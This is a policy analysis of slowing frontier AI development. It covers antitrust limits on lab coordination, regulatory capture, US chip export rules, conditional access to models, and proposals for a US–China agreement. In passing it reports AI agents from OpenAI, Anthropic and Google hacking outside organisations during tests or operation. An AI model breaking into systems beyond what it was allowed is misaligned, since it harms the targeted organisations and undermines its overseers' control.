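A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust law. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. Regulators also have reason to be suspicious of joint delays. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's four big carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution, and the companies settled.

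AI companies would have a better case if the pause were part of a genuine safety standard, since courts usually judge standards by the rule of reason. They could argue that testing makes their products better and that customers would not buy models they couldn't trust. It is uncertain whether a court would accept these arguments for a pause lasting months. The Sherman Act lawsuit filed against four AI companies may provide an early test.

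Some forms of coordination are safer:

- A company can slow down for its own reasons and tell the public why.
- Companies can share what they learn about dangers and safeguards, preferably through an outside body, and leave out prices, customers and release dates.
- They can lobby together for a law that slows them all down. The courts protect joint lobbying even when the law would reduce competition.
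- They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer does not stop customers or competitors from suing, and those who win can collect three times their losses.

Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk by requiring a pause or by exempting safety agreements. Approval from the White House is not enough, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that federal officials had tacitly approved it. The accord's signatories still need to be careful about what they agree to at their regular meetings.

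Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, which is true of any work it does alone. Amodei said that some coordination is legally difficult, and this applies to the promises that would matter most in a bargain. An unconditional promise to slow down is fairly safe legally but gives rivals no reason to follow. A promise to slow down only if rivals do gives them a reason, but it sounds like an invitation to make an illegal agreement. That legal risk may partly explain why the companies' 2026 pledges asked for so little in return.

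### Regulatory capture and calls for a ban

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the authorities to serve its interests, for example through rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from California's AI safety law. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar criticism, arguing that rules suited to developers with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. He also objected that Amodei had not said who would control the officials with power to stop a model.

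The waiting period would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so the start-up objection to it is weak. The waiting period could still help Anthropic, because if every developer waits 90 days, the company in front stays in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei should not set the pace, partly because his company was already winning.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI liked Amodei's essay but pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft in October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent, according to Common Dreams. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought passing it might be no better than passing nothing. He also notes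 that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to satisfy California's law, and he worries that a company could treat risk reports the same way.

In November Amodei answered several of these complaints. He asked for federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and for companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the rules. He also promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock suggested an easy way to check: draft the strong bill that Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

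Those who want a ban think pacing does not address the problem. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, said that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so companies could carry on as before with an official "stamp of approval".

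Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this. Zvi objects that Amodei has not said whether he would support a pause that included everyone, which would remove the worry about authoritarian states. Altman and Brockman also want to continue, though they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Westover and Sheffield's objection applies to both Anthropic and OpenAI, because each would rely on evidence of safety that nobody yet knows how to judge.

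### Why rivals moved

The best evidence that Anthropic's example worked is that OpenAI also promised, within days, to admit evaluators, and Altman credited Amodei with the idea. But Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks" (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Those discussions began before the essay appeared and after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. The hack probably gave OpenAI a reason to act, and Anthropic then suggested a specific measure.

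Anthropic had less influence on OpenAI's more costly decisions. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its September pause also came before Anthropic disclosed any delay in pretraining, so Anthropic may have been following OpenAI. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, but Anthropic had admitted in July that its models had hacked three organisations.

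Google did not visibly slow down after an incident of its own or a rival's restraint. On 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, it disclosed that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies during a test in May. One of its managers said that month that Google was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Google then released its four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, the last more than three weeks after Anthropic's listing documents mentioned the delay. It had probably trained those models before it could react to the incident or the delay, though, so its next large training run will be better evidence of how it responds.

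Public pressure had also grown. The September endorsements came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) noted that by the end of November, the balance of power in Washington was about to shift after the midterm elections and more politicians were calling for restrictions. Companies that expect a law have good reason to propose one they can accept, whatever their rivals do.

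By then, OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators and had signed the accord alongside its main competitors. It still complained that it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company that is willing to wait if its rivals do needs this information, and none of the pledges had yet provided it.

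## Chips and models supplied on conditions

When a company ignored its rivals' slowdown pledges in 2026, those rivals had nothing they could withhold from it. The government of a leading state has more leverage because it can decide who gets advanced AI chips. In three sets of rules between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States attached many conditions to the supply of chips to protect its lead and, in one case, to raise money. None of these conditions offered chips to a follower in return for restraint in developing AI.

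### Why chips suit a conditional offer

Few countries can make the best chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. If these countries refuse to supply a follower, it will struggle to find chips of the same quality elsewhere.

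Chips are also easier to count than most of what goes into an AI model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Suppose inspectors find 10,000 chips in a data centre, each able to sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In 90 days, those chips can perform at most about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to train a model that needs 10²⁶. Inspectors can work this out without seeing the owner's code.

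The calculation fails if it omits some chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls, and the company denies diverting chips to China.

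A follower also has to keep buying chips. If it loses its supply, it keeps the chips it has, but they soon fall short. If the computing power a developer needs to keep up doubles every year, the follower has half of what it needs one year after a cut-off and a quarter after two. A restraint agreement could weaken the supplier's leverage, because a cap on training would also reduce the need for new chips.

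Conditional supply would begin with a licence to buy or rent chips. The licence would require the customer, for example, to test its models for dangerous capabilities and declare every large training run. Inspectors would compare the declared runs with the number of chips and the electricity used. If the customer broke the terms, the supplier would cut it off, much as nuclear suppliers can stop sending fuel.

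### Two proposals

O'Keefe modelled *Chips for Peace* loosely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers to a common safety standard. They would share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer members, to compensate for the cost of regulation. They would also control chips, cloud computing and model weights to keep high-risk AI away from non-members, who could otherwise undercut the regulation.

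An international body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The body's experts would inspect members, and members would also review each other. A state that broke the rules could be expelled, losing access to frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe recognises that a state might collect chips or model weights and then leave. The benefits therefore have to be useful to the recipient but of little help to a defector. Some items on O'Keefe's list meet this requirement better than others. A state that left would lose computing power reserved for running models in a member's data centre, but it would keep cash and trained staff.

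The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose is "conditional" in another sense, in that governments would pause a model's development if their AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Developers above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo audits. To attract members, Scholefield and colleagues consider joint research, benefit sharing and trade, and find the last two most promising. The trade incentive comes from an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and others, in which an international organisation certifies states that meet its standards, and certified states have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, each new member would increase the trade that states lose by staying out.

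Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, whereas O'Keefe would start with the United States and its allies, and leaves open whether to admit states that are not democracies. Losing access to chips is a serious threat to a small country that wants to use AI, but the threat's force against China depends on how long China needs foreign chips. Neither proposal includes an estimate of how much computing power it would take to persuade any particular state to join.

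### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule that would have set conditions on chip exports to most of the world. The rule divided countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies would face almost no restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would remain barred. Most countries fell in between and would face limits on how many chips they could receive.

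One motive for the conditions was that Chinese companies were getting around existing controls by renting chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel pointed to Malaysia, which had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of the new capacity served Chinese companies.

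Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the rule let data-centre operators qualify for special authorisations by meeting conditions on security and access. A "national" authorisation set a limit on chips for each country, while a "universal" one restricted where in the world an operator could place its computing power. The rule also introduced controls on the weights of advanced models.

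Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. The rule was still the closest the United States had come to a worldwide system of conditional supply. An operator could earn easier access to chips by protecting chips and model weights, but it would have got nothing extra if its customers tested their models carefully.

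### The H200 sales to China

The H200 is an older Nvidia chip that is still very useful for training AI. The United States had barred its sale to China, but changed course in 2025 after trade negotiations with Beijing. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms. Officials would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming that they should refuse. The bureau, which is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, required exporters to show, among other things, that:

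- an independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment in the United States, to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than declared;
- China's total supply of a given chip would be at most half of what American customers had received, measured in computing power;
- the sales would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them;
- the chips would not go to military or weapons users, and the buyer would screen anyone who used them remotely.

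If American customers had received a million H200s since the chip went on sale, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap keeps China's stock of these chips below America's, but it doesn't limit what a Chinese developer can do with them.

The day before the rule took effect, President Trump ordered a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not intended for use there, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains. Most of these chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States on the way to China because an American laboratory has to test them first, so they incur the tariff as imports. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips when they enter. The tariff also gives Washington a financial interest in further sales, which makes a threat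 to stop them slightly less believable.

But Beijing let in very few of the chips. It first told companies to hold off, and in July was considering approving about 200,000, less than half of what they had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Late in the year, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong.

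Chinese companies wanted to buy more of these chips than their government allowed. A leading state that hopes to trade chips for restraint therefore has to persuade the follower's government. Companies' demand is a poor guide to what that government would concede, because it may see dependence on foreign chips as a greater danger than a shortage.

### Rented computing

In November 2026 the American government introduced a rule to control overseas rentals. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later serves such a customer. Data centres that were already serving one have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.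 Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that files monthly reports.

The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level above which European law presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 750 chips in each of several unconnected places, but it would have trouble using them together to train one large model.

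Rented computing is the form of supply best suited to a conditional offer, because the supplier keeps the chips. The November rule gives the US government much of what it would need to make such an offer. Data centres must know who their customers are, officials review each application, and a customer can lose access. The government could, in principle, approve rentals for Chinese developers that accept inspections and safety tests, but it has set no such standard.

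It is also unclear how far the government's legal authority extends. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department previously advised that its export rules did not cover computing power provided as a service, and sought a new law to cover it. The department now maintains that providing this service to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

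In less than two years, Washington published worldwide limits and abandoned them, barred the H200 and then allowed it, and restricted rentals that many companies had thought were legal. A follower that accepted restraint in exchange for chips would therefore have to worry that the next policy would cut it off anyway. This gives the leader its own commitment problem, which it could reduce by putting the supply terms in a treaty or by letting the follower stock up on spare parts.

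China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and accused Washington of going against a common understanding between the two countries, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Chips are already part of a wider bargain over trade and diplomatic relations, so any demand for AI restraint would have to compete with those aims.

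### What the conditions were for

The conditions in the three sets of rules fall into these groups:

| Rules | Security and the American lead | Revenue | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Country groups, limits on chips, secure data centres, controls on model weights | None | No standard for developing models |
| H200 terms, January 2026 | Testing of chips, a volume cap, priority for American customers, checks on users | 25% tariff | No standard for developing models, though the ban on weapons uses covers some kinds of misuse |
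| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licences for large rentals and for five countries, checks on customers | None | No standard for developing models |

None of the conditions required a developer to slow down, test its models for dangerous capabilities or wait before training the next one. The limits on chips may well have slowed some developers, but they were not an inducement to accept restraint, because a Chinese company that paused a dangerous project would not have qualified for any more chips.

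The American government has mostly treated chip controls as a way to stay ahead. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States continue to build data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking it in AI computing. A government with this aim has little reason to reward a rival's restraint with more computing power. It would have to value the rival's caution more than the part of its lead it would give up by supplying the chips.

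### Access to models

A leader can also supply models on conditions. A leading company could give a follower its newest model on the day of release if the follower had passed agreed safety tests, and three months later if it had not. Anthropic's delay of Mythos showed that staggered releases are already possible.

Companies also refuse certain customers. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Such bans seem hard to enforce, given the 151 million messages that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The remote-access rule requires large overseas data centres to have a licence when they supply models to Chinese companies as well as when they train them, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also removed the diffusion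 rule's controls on exporting model weights.

How the leader supplied the model determines what it can take back. If the model runs on the leader's computers, the leader can cut off a follower's access. The follower would keep what it had gained from distillation but couldn't learn from the next version, so it still has something to lose.

A leader that hands over a model's weights gives up nearly all of this control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Someone could copy it over an ordinary business connection of one gigabit a second in a little over two hours. Chips that run a model only with permission might help, but O'Keefe considers such hardware controls speculative.

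Free downloadable models also limit the value of access to closed ones. If the best of them are four months behind the best closed models, as Epoch AI estimates, a customer that loses access falls back by roughly four months. This may be a serious loss for a software company, but a government is unlikely to give up a frontier programme to avoid it. Conditional access is probably most useful for winning over states that want to use AI without building it.

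### Whether denial speeds up substitutes

Nvidia lobbied against the remote-access rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States. The usual argument is that restrictions give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, whose revenue helps them develop better chips. If they caught up, Washington would permanently lose its leverage after gaining a few years. O'Keefe partly agrees, accepting that *Chips for Peace* would be seriously weaker if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside it.

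China has already made much progress in replacing American chips with its own. By August 2026, Chinese-made chips dominated new sales in China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Chinese companies can still do much of their work on American chips that they rent abroad or bought earlier, so this is compatible with 80,000 Hours' forecast that American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If the new rule prevents that, China will have less computing power in total, and Chinese chips will provide a larger share of it.

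Chinese developers still seem short of computing power. CNA reports that domestic chips cannot yet match Nvidia's H200, and that by the end of October sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow. They would have had less reason to if Chinese chips were equally good and plentiful. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China.

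American policy is only part of the reason prices are high, since Beijing is also keeping hundreds of thousands of H200s out. This weakens Nvidia's argument that sales would preserve American influence, because Beijing protected its own chipmakers both before and after Washington allowed H200 sales. How quickly China replaces American chips with its own may depend more on restrictions on chipmaking equipment and advanced memory, which limit how many good chips it can produce, than on whether the United States sells it finished chips.

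Chips could still be valuable to Chinese developers for the next few years, particularly for training. But Beijing has already turned away most of the H200s it could have had, even though getting them did not require any limits on AI development. Washington would probably have to offer better chips, on terms Beijing could trust to last, to get restraint in return.

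## Proposals for a US–China agreement backed by the American lead

The Chinese government has turned away most of the H200 chips it could have had, so Washington would need a better offer, a threat, or both to get it to agree to restraint. The proposals for such a deal differ mainly in how much of its lead the United States would give up. Amodei and Anthropic would first extend the lead, while researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, would give it up.

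### Lengthening the lead first

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* set out an early version of negotiating from strength, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, keep chips from adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until its remaining rivals were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

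Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that members of the coalition share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Countries that are not natural allies could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. To join, the Chinese government would therefore have to change how it rules, a much bigger concession than slowing down its AI developers. It seems very unlikely to make that concession in exchange for chips.

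In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic argues that the United States could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by stopping chip smuggling, closing off overseas data centres and curbing distillation. China would then reach the American capabilities of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects safety talks to go best with such a lead, because Washington would have more leverage over Beijing. It also fears that in a close race, companies on both sides would skip precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate them. But Anthropic doesn't say what the United States would offer Beijing, or what limits American companies would accept in return.

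A longer lead could make AI safer even without an agreement with China. According to Infocom's summary of his 30 November essay, Amodei argues that tighter export controls would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully. If every American developer waited 90 days after each new model while China kept going, each wait would shorten the lead by about three months. A 24-month lead would cover eight such waits, and an eight-month lead fewer than three.

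The case for using the longer lead as a bargaining tool is weaker. The threat to withhold chips is credible, since the United States has its own reasons to withhold them. But Beijing gains nothing by conceding if the controls will stay anyway, and neither Amodei nor Anthropic offers to lift them in exchange for restraint, except through eventual membership of the coalition.

A longer lead also makes American promises harder to believe. In the invented example from the discussion of timing, a leader whose chance of winning had risen to 95% could push the follower's minimum down to 3.5. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II marines. A Chinese official who believed him would want binding protection before the gap opened. Anthropic describes the competition as a continuing contest with no finish line, which sounds less threatening,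 but it expects more computing power to turn into "a durable lead in AI itself".

### Preparing for a deal while the lead grows

The Institute for Progress (IFP) also wants a longer lead, but it would use the time to prepare for an agreement. It estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power and a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the computing advantage to well over a hundredfold, which IFP thinks would add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven more, according to an American industry estimate. IFP's best case is a lead of over two years. The current lead and the gain from stopping distillation total about 15 months, so the controls would have to add at least nine, which is a lot to expect.

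Even a two-year lead would only delay China. IFP notes that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about two years. The United States could slow down alone for a while, but would eventually need China to take precautions too.

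IFP proposes slowing automated AI research only once that research crosses thresholds associated with severe risks. Developers would then move staff and computing power to safety research or to applications of existing AI. Before that, Washington would use its official dialogue with Beijing to draw up common guidelines and discuss which tools each side would use to verify compliance. One possible tool is a power meter at a data centre. Training a large model produces big, coordinated peaks in electricity use, while running a finished model tends to use power more evenly. A developer might disguise training as ordinary use, so IFP wants prize competitions for tools that resist tampering. American intelligence agencies would also look for undeclared data centres.

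China has little reason to refuse such talks, since it would learn something about American safety methods without having to accept any limits. A real restraint agreement would require more of China, and IFP's recommendation for the dialogue doesn't specify what China would get in return. The recommendation is also part of a plan to cut China's supply of chips further. Verification could make up for some of the resulting distrust if Chinese inspectors could check American data centres too. But inspectors who confirmed that a training run had stopped might still not know how Washington intended to use the models it already had.

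### Trading throttling for pacing

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The obvious way to throttle China's AI development is to restrict its access to chips. They propose in their subtitle to "trade throttling for pacing", so Washington could give up its means of holding China back in exchange for a pacing deal.

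In the example of a leader with an 80% chance of winning, the leader can expect 56 without a deal and the follower 14. Suppose throttling would raise the leader's chance to 95% but cost it 5 in lost sales and retaliation. The leader would then expect 61.5 and the follower 3.5. The leader gains by carrying out the threat, so the follower should believe it. But a deal is worth 90 in total, and the leader would still prefer one as long as the follower's share was below 28.5. If the follower got 20, for instance, both would be better off than under throttling or in the present race.

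An equal split, which would give each side 45, is harder to reach. The leader would accept it only if it thought an open race carried a risk of disaster above about 47%. If the leader had no way to throttle the follower, that threshold would be about 44%. A more effective threat therefore makes the leader less willing to treat the follower as an equal, which is a problem if China will refuse anything that looks like permanent second place.

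Whether a deal has that effect depends on what it limits. If both countries froze their AI at its present level, the American lead would last as long as the freeze. A common ceiling at the present American level would let China catch up in about eight months. Neither country could then go further until both agreed that it was safe. The United States would lose its lead but keep everything it had already built, and China would lose the chance to overtake it.

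Washington can slow China's AI development, but its willingness to do so has varied. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent months pushing for the November rule on remote access, while Trump and some of his advisers held back to protect relations with Xi Jinping. Asked about the dispute, Trump said that one view was "you don't want to insult China", and that neither side was wrong or right.

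American officials also say export controls are not up for negotiation. This rules out the exchange in Goldstein and Salib's subtitle, because a threat can win concessions only if conceding avoids the punishment. Even if Washington offered to lift the controls, its policy changes since 2025 would make the offer hard to trust, and any chips China stockpiled as insurance would help it race again if the deal broke down.

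### A treaty that gives up the lead

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and agreed on which methods worked. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

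The main limits concern the number of operations used to train a model:

| Size of training run or group of chips | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring needed |
| More than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place | Only in monitored facilities |

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the ban would allow. At the speed assumed earlier for such chips, 16 of them would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. After two more years of such improvement, 16 chips could train in under seven months a model that would take them five years today. The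 treaty would therefore also ban research that advanced general AI, but would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council. Other countries could gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses by joining, and might face economic sanctions if they refused. If a country was working towards superintelligence, members could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. These threats are credible against most countries if both powers support them, but they would do much less to hold the two powers to their own promises. Each would monitor the other closely and could resume development if it found a violation.

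China would gain more from this treaty than from the other proposals, because its main rival would stop too. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments. Suppose racing carries that risk, the winner gets a prize worth 100, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning if humanity survives. Suppose also that a treaty would remove the risk and eventually split the prize equally. If extinction were no worse than losing the race, the leader could expect 72 from racing and the follower 18, while each could expect 50 from the treaty. The leader would prefer the treaty only if it counted extinction as a loss of more than 220, a little over twice the value of the prize. That is a modest value to put on humanity's survival, but Trump has called losing the AI race "not acceptable", and a leader who thinks the risk is much smaller than 10%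 would have to count extinction as a much larger loss to prefer the treaty.

The treaty doesn't require the United States to lengthen its lead first, so China has less reason to fear how Washington will use that lead. But the two countries wouldn't be equal at first. American companies could keep using their existing models, and China couldn't legally train new ones to match them. The United States would also keep its larger stock of chips, so it would probably be ahead again if the treaty collapsed. Beijing might ask for access to the best American models, or for limits on the number of chips.

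Scher and colleagues warn that stopping is much easier before developers have trained dangerous systems, because afterwards a treaty would also have to control how people run them. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July 2026, so a treaty would probably need such controls. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

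The four approaches compare as follows:

| Proposal | What the United States gives up | What Beijing gains over no deal | Is the threat credible? | Does a growing lead undermine the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic | Nothing until the lead is longer | Chips and trade, if it changes how it uses AI at home | Yes, but concessions on AI development would not lift the controls | Yes, badly |
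| IFP | Nothing at first, some automated research later | Shared guidelines and a say in verification | Yes, with the same drawback | Yes, though mutual inspection would help |
| Goldstein and Salib | The use of throttling, and a permanent lead | Relief from throttling and a chance to catch up | Washington has the means, but its will is uncertain | Yes, if it throttles before it makes an offer |
| Scher and colleagues | Its lead | A halt by its main rival and a lower risk of catastrophe | Against smaller countries, yes | The lead does not grow, but the larger stock of chips remains |

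To combine a longer lead with a more believable promise to ease controls, Washington could state now which ones it would ease in return for which Chinese commitments. Beijing could then see how to get the controls eased before they had their full effect. Ideally, Congress would write those terms into law.

### Beijing's reply and its own proposals

Amodei's September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Two days later, China's commerce ministry treated the chief executive's personal essay as if it were American policy, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

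The state-run newspaper Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require cooperation with China, yet wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people say AI decides national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

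A state newspaper's choice of experts reveals little about what Beijing would accept in private, but Xiang has found a real weakness in the strategy. Amodei asks China to trust that the United States, while trying to widen its lead, will offer fair terms afterwards, and he hasn't said what those terms would be. Xiao's point is also fair, since the controls Anthropic recommends on security grounds would hold back its competitors.

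China's own proposals emphasise equal standing and access to technology. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing according to risk, human control of AI, and equal rights for all countries to develop it. The initiative also opposed using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. Neither proposal would cap the capability of frontier models, but they would appeal to countries that fear the United States will shut them out, including many whose support Amodei's coalition would need.

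According to the Los Angeles Times, China also claims that it wants specialised AI for its industries rather than an all-powerful superintelligence, and that the real danger is the largely unchecked American private sector. If China wanted only specialised AI, it would lose little under the draft treaty, which permits such systems. But Chinese companies are also building general models such as Kimi K3. Washington could test whether China means what it says by offering a mutual limit on training general models, which Beijing would find harder to dismiss as containment.

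### The official dialogue, from Washington to Shenzhen

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up an AI safety channel, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Each government would use it to alert the other to serious incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

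On 10 November Bessent said that the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models at their next round of talks, in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later they still hadn't said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

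Bessent was due to meet He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency channel. The two had met in New York and agreed in principle to coordinate, but had produced few tangible results. The remote-access rule had come out three days before the summit. Daniel Remler of CNAS, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, expected Chinese officials to bring up the export controls whatever Washington said about them.

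The main AI result that Bessent announced afterwards was that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". He said this in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side explained how the military understanding would work.

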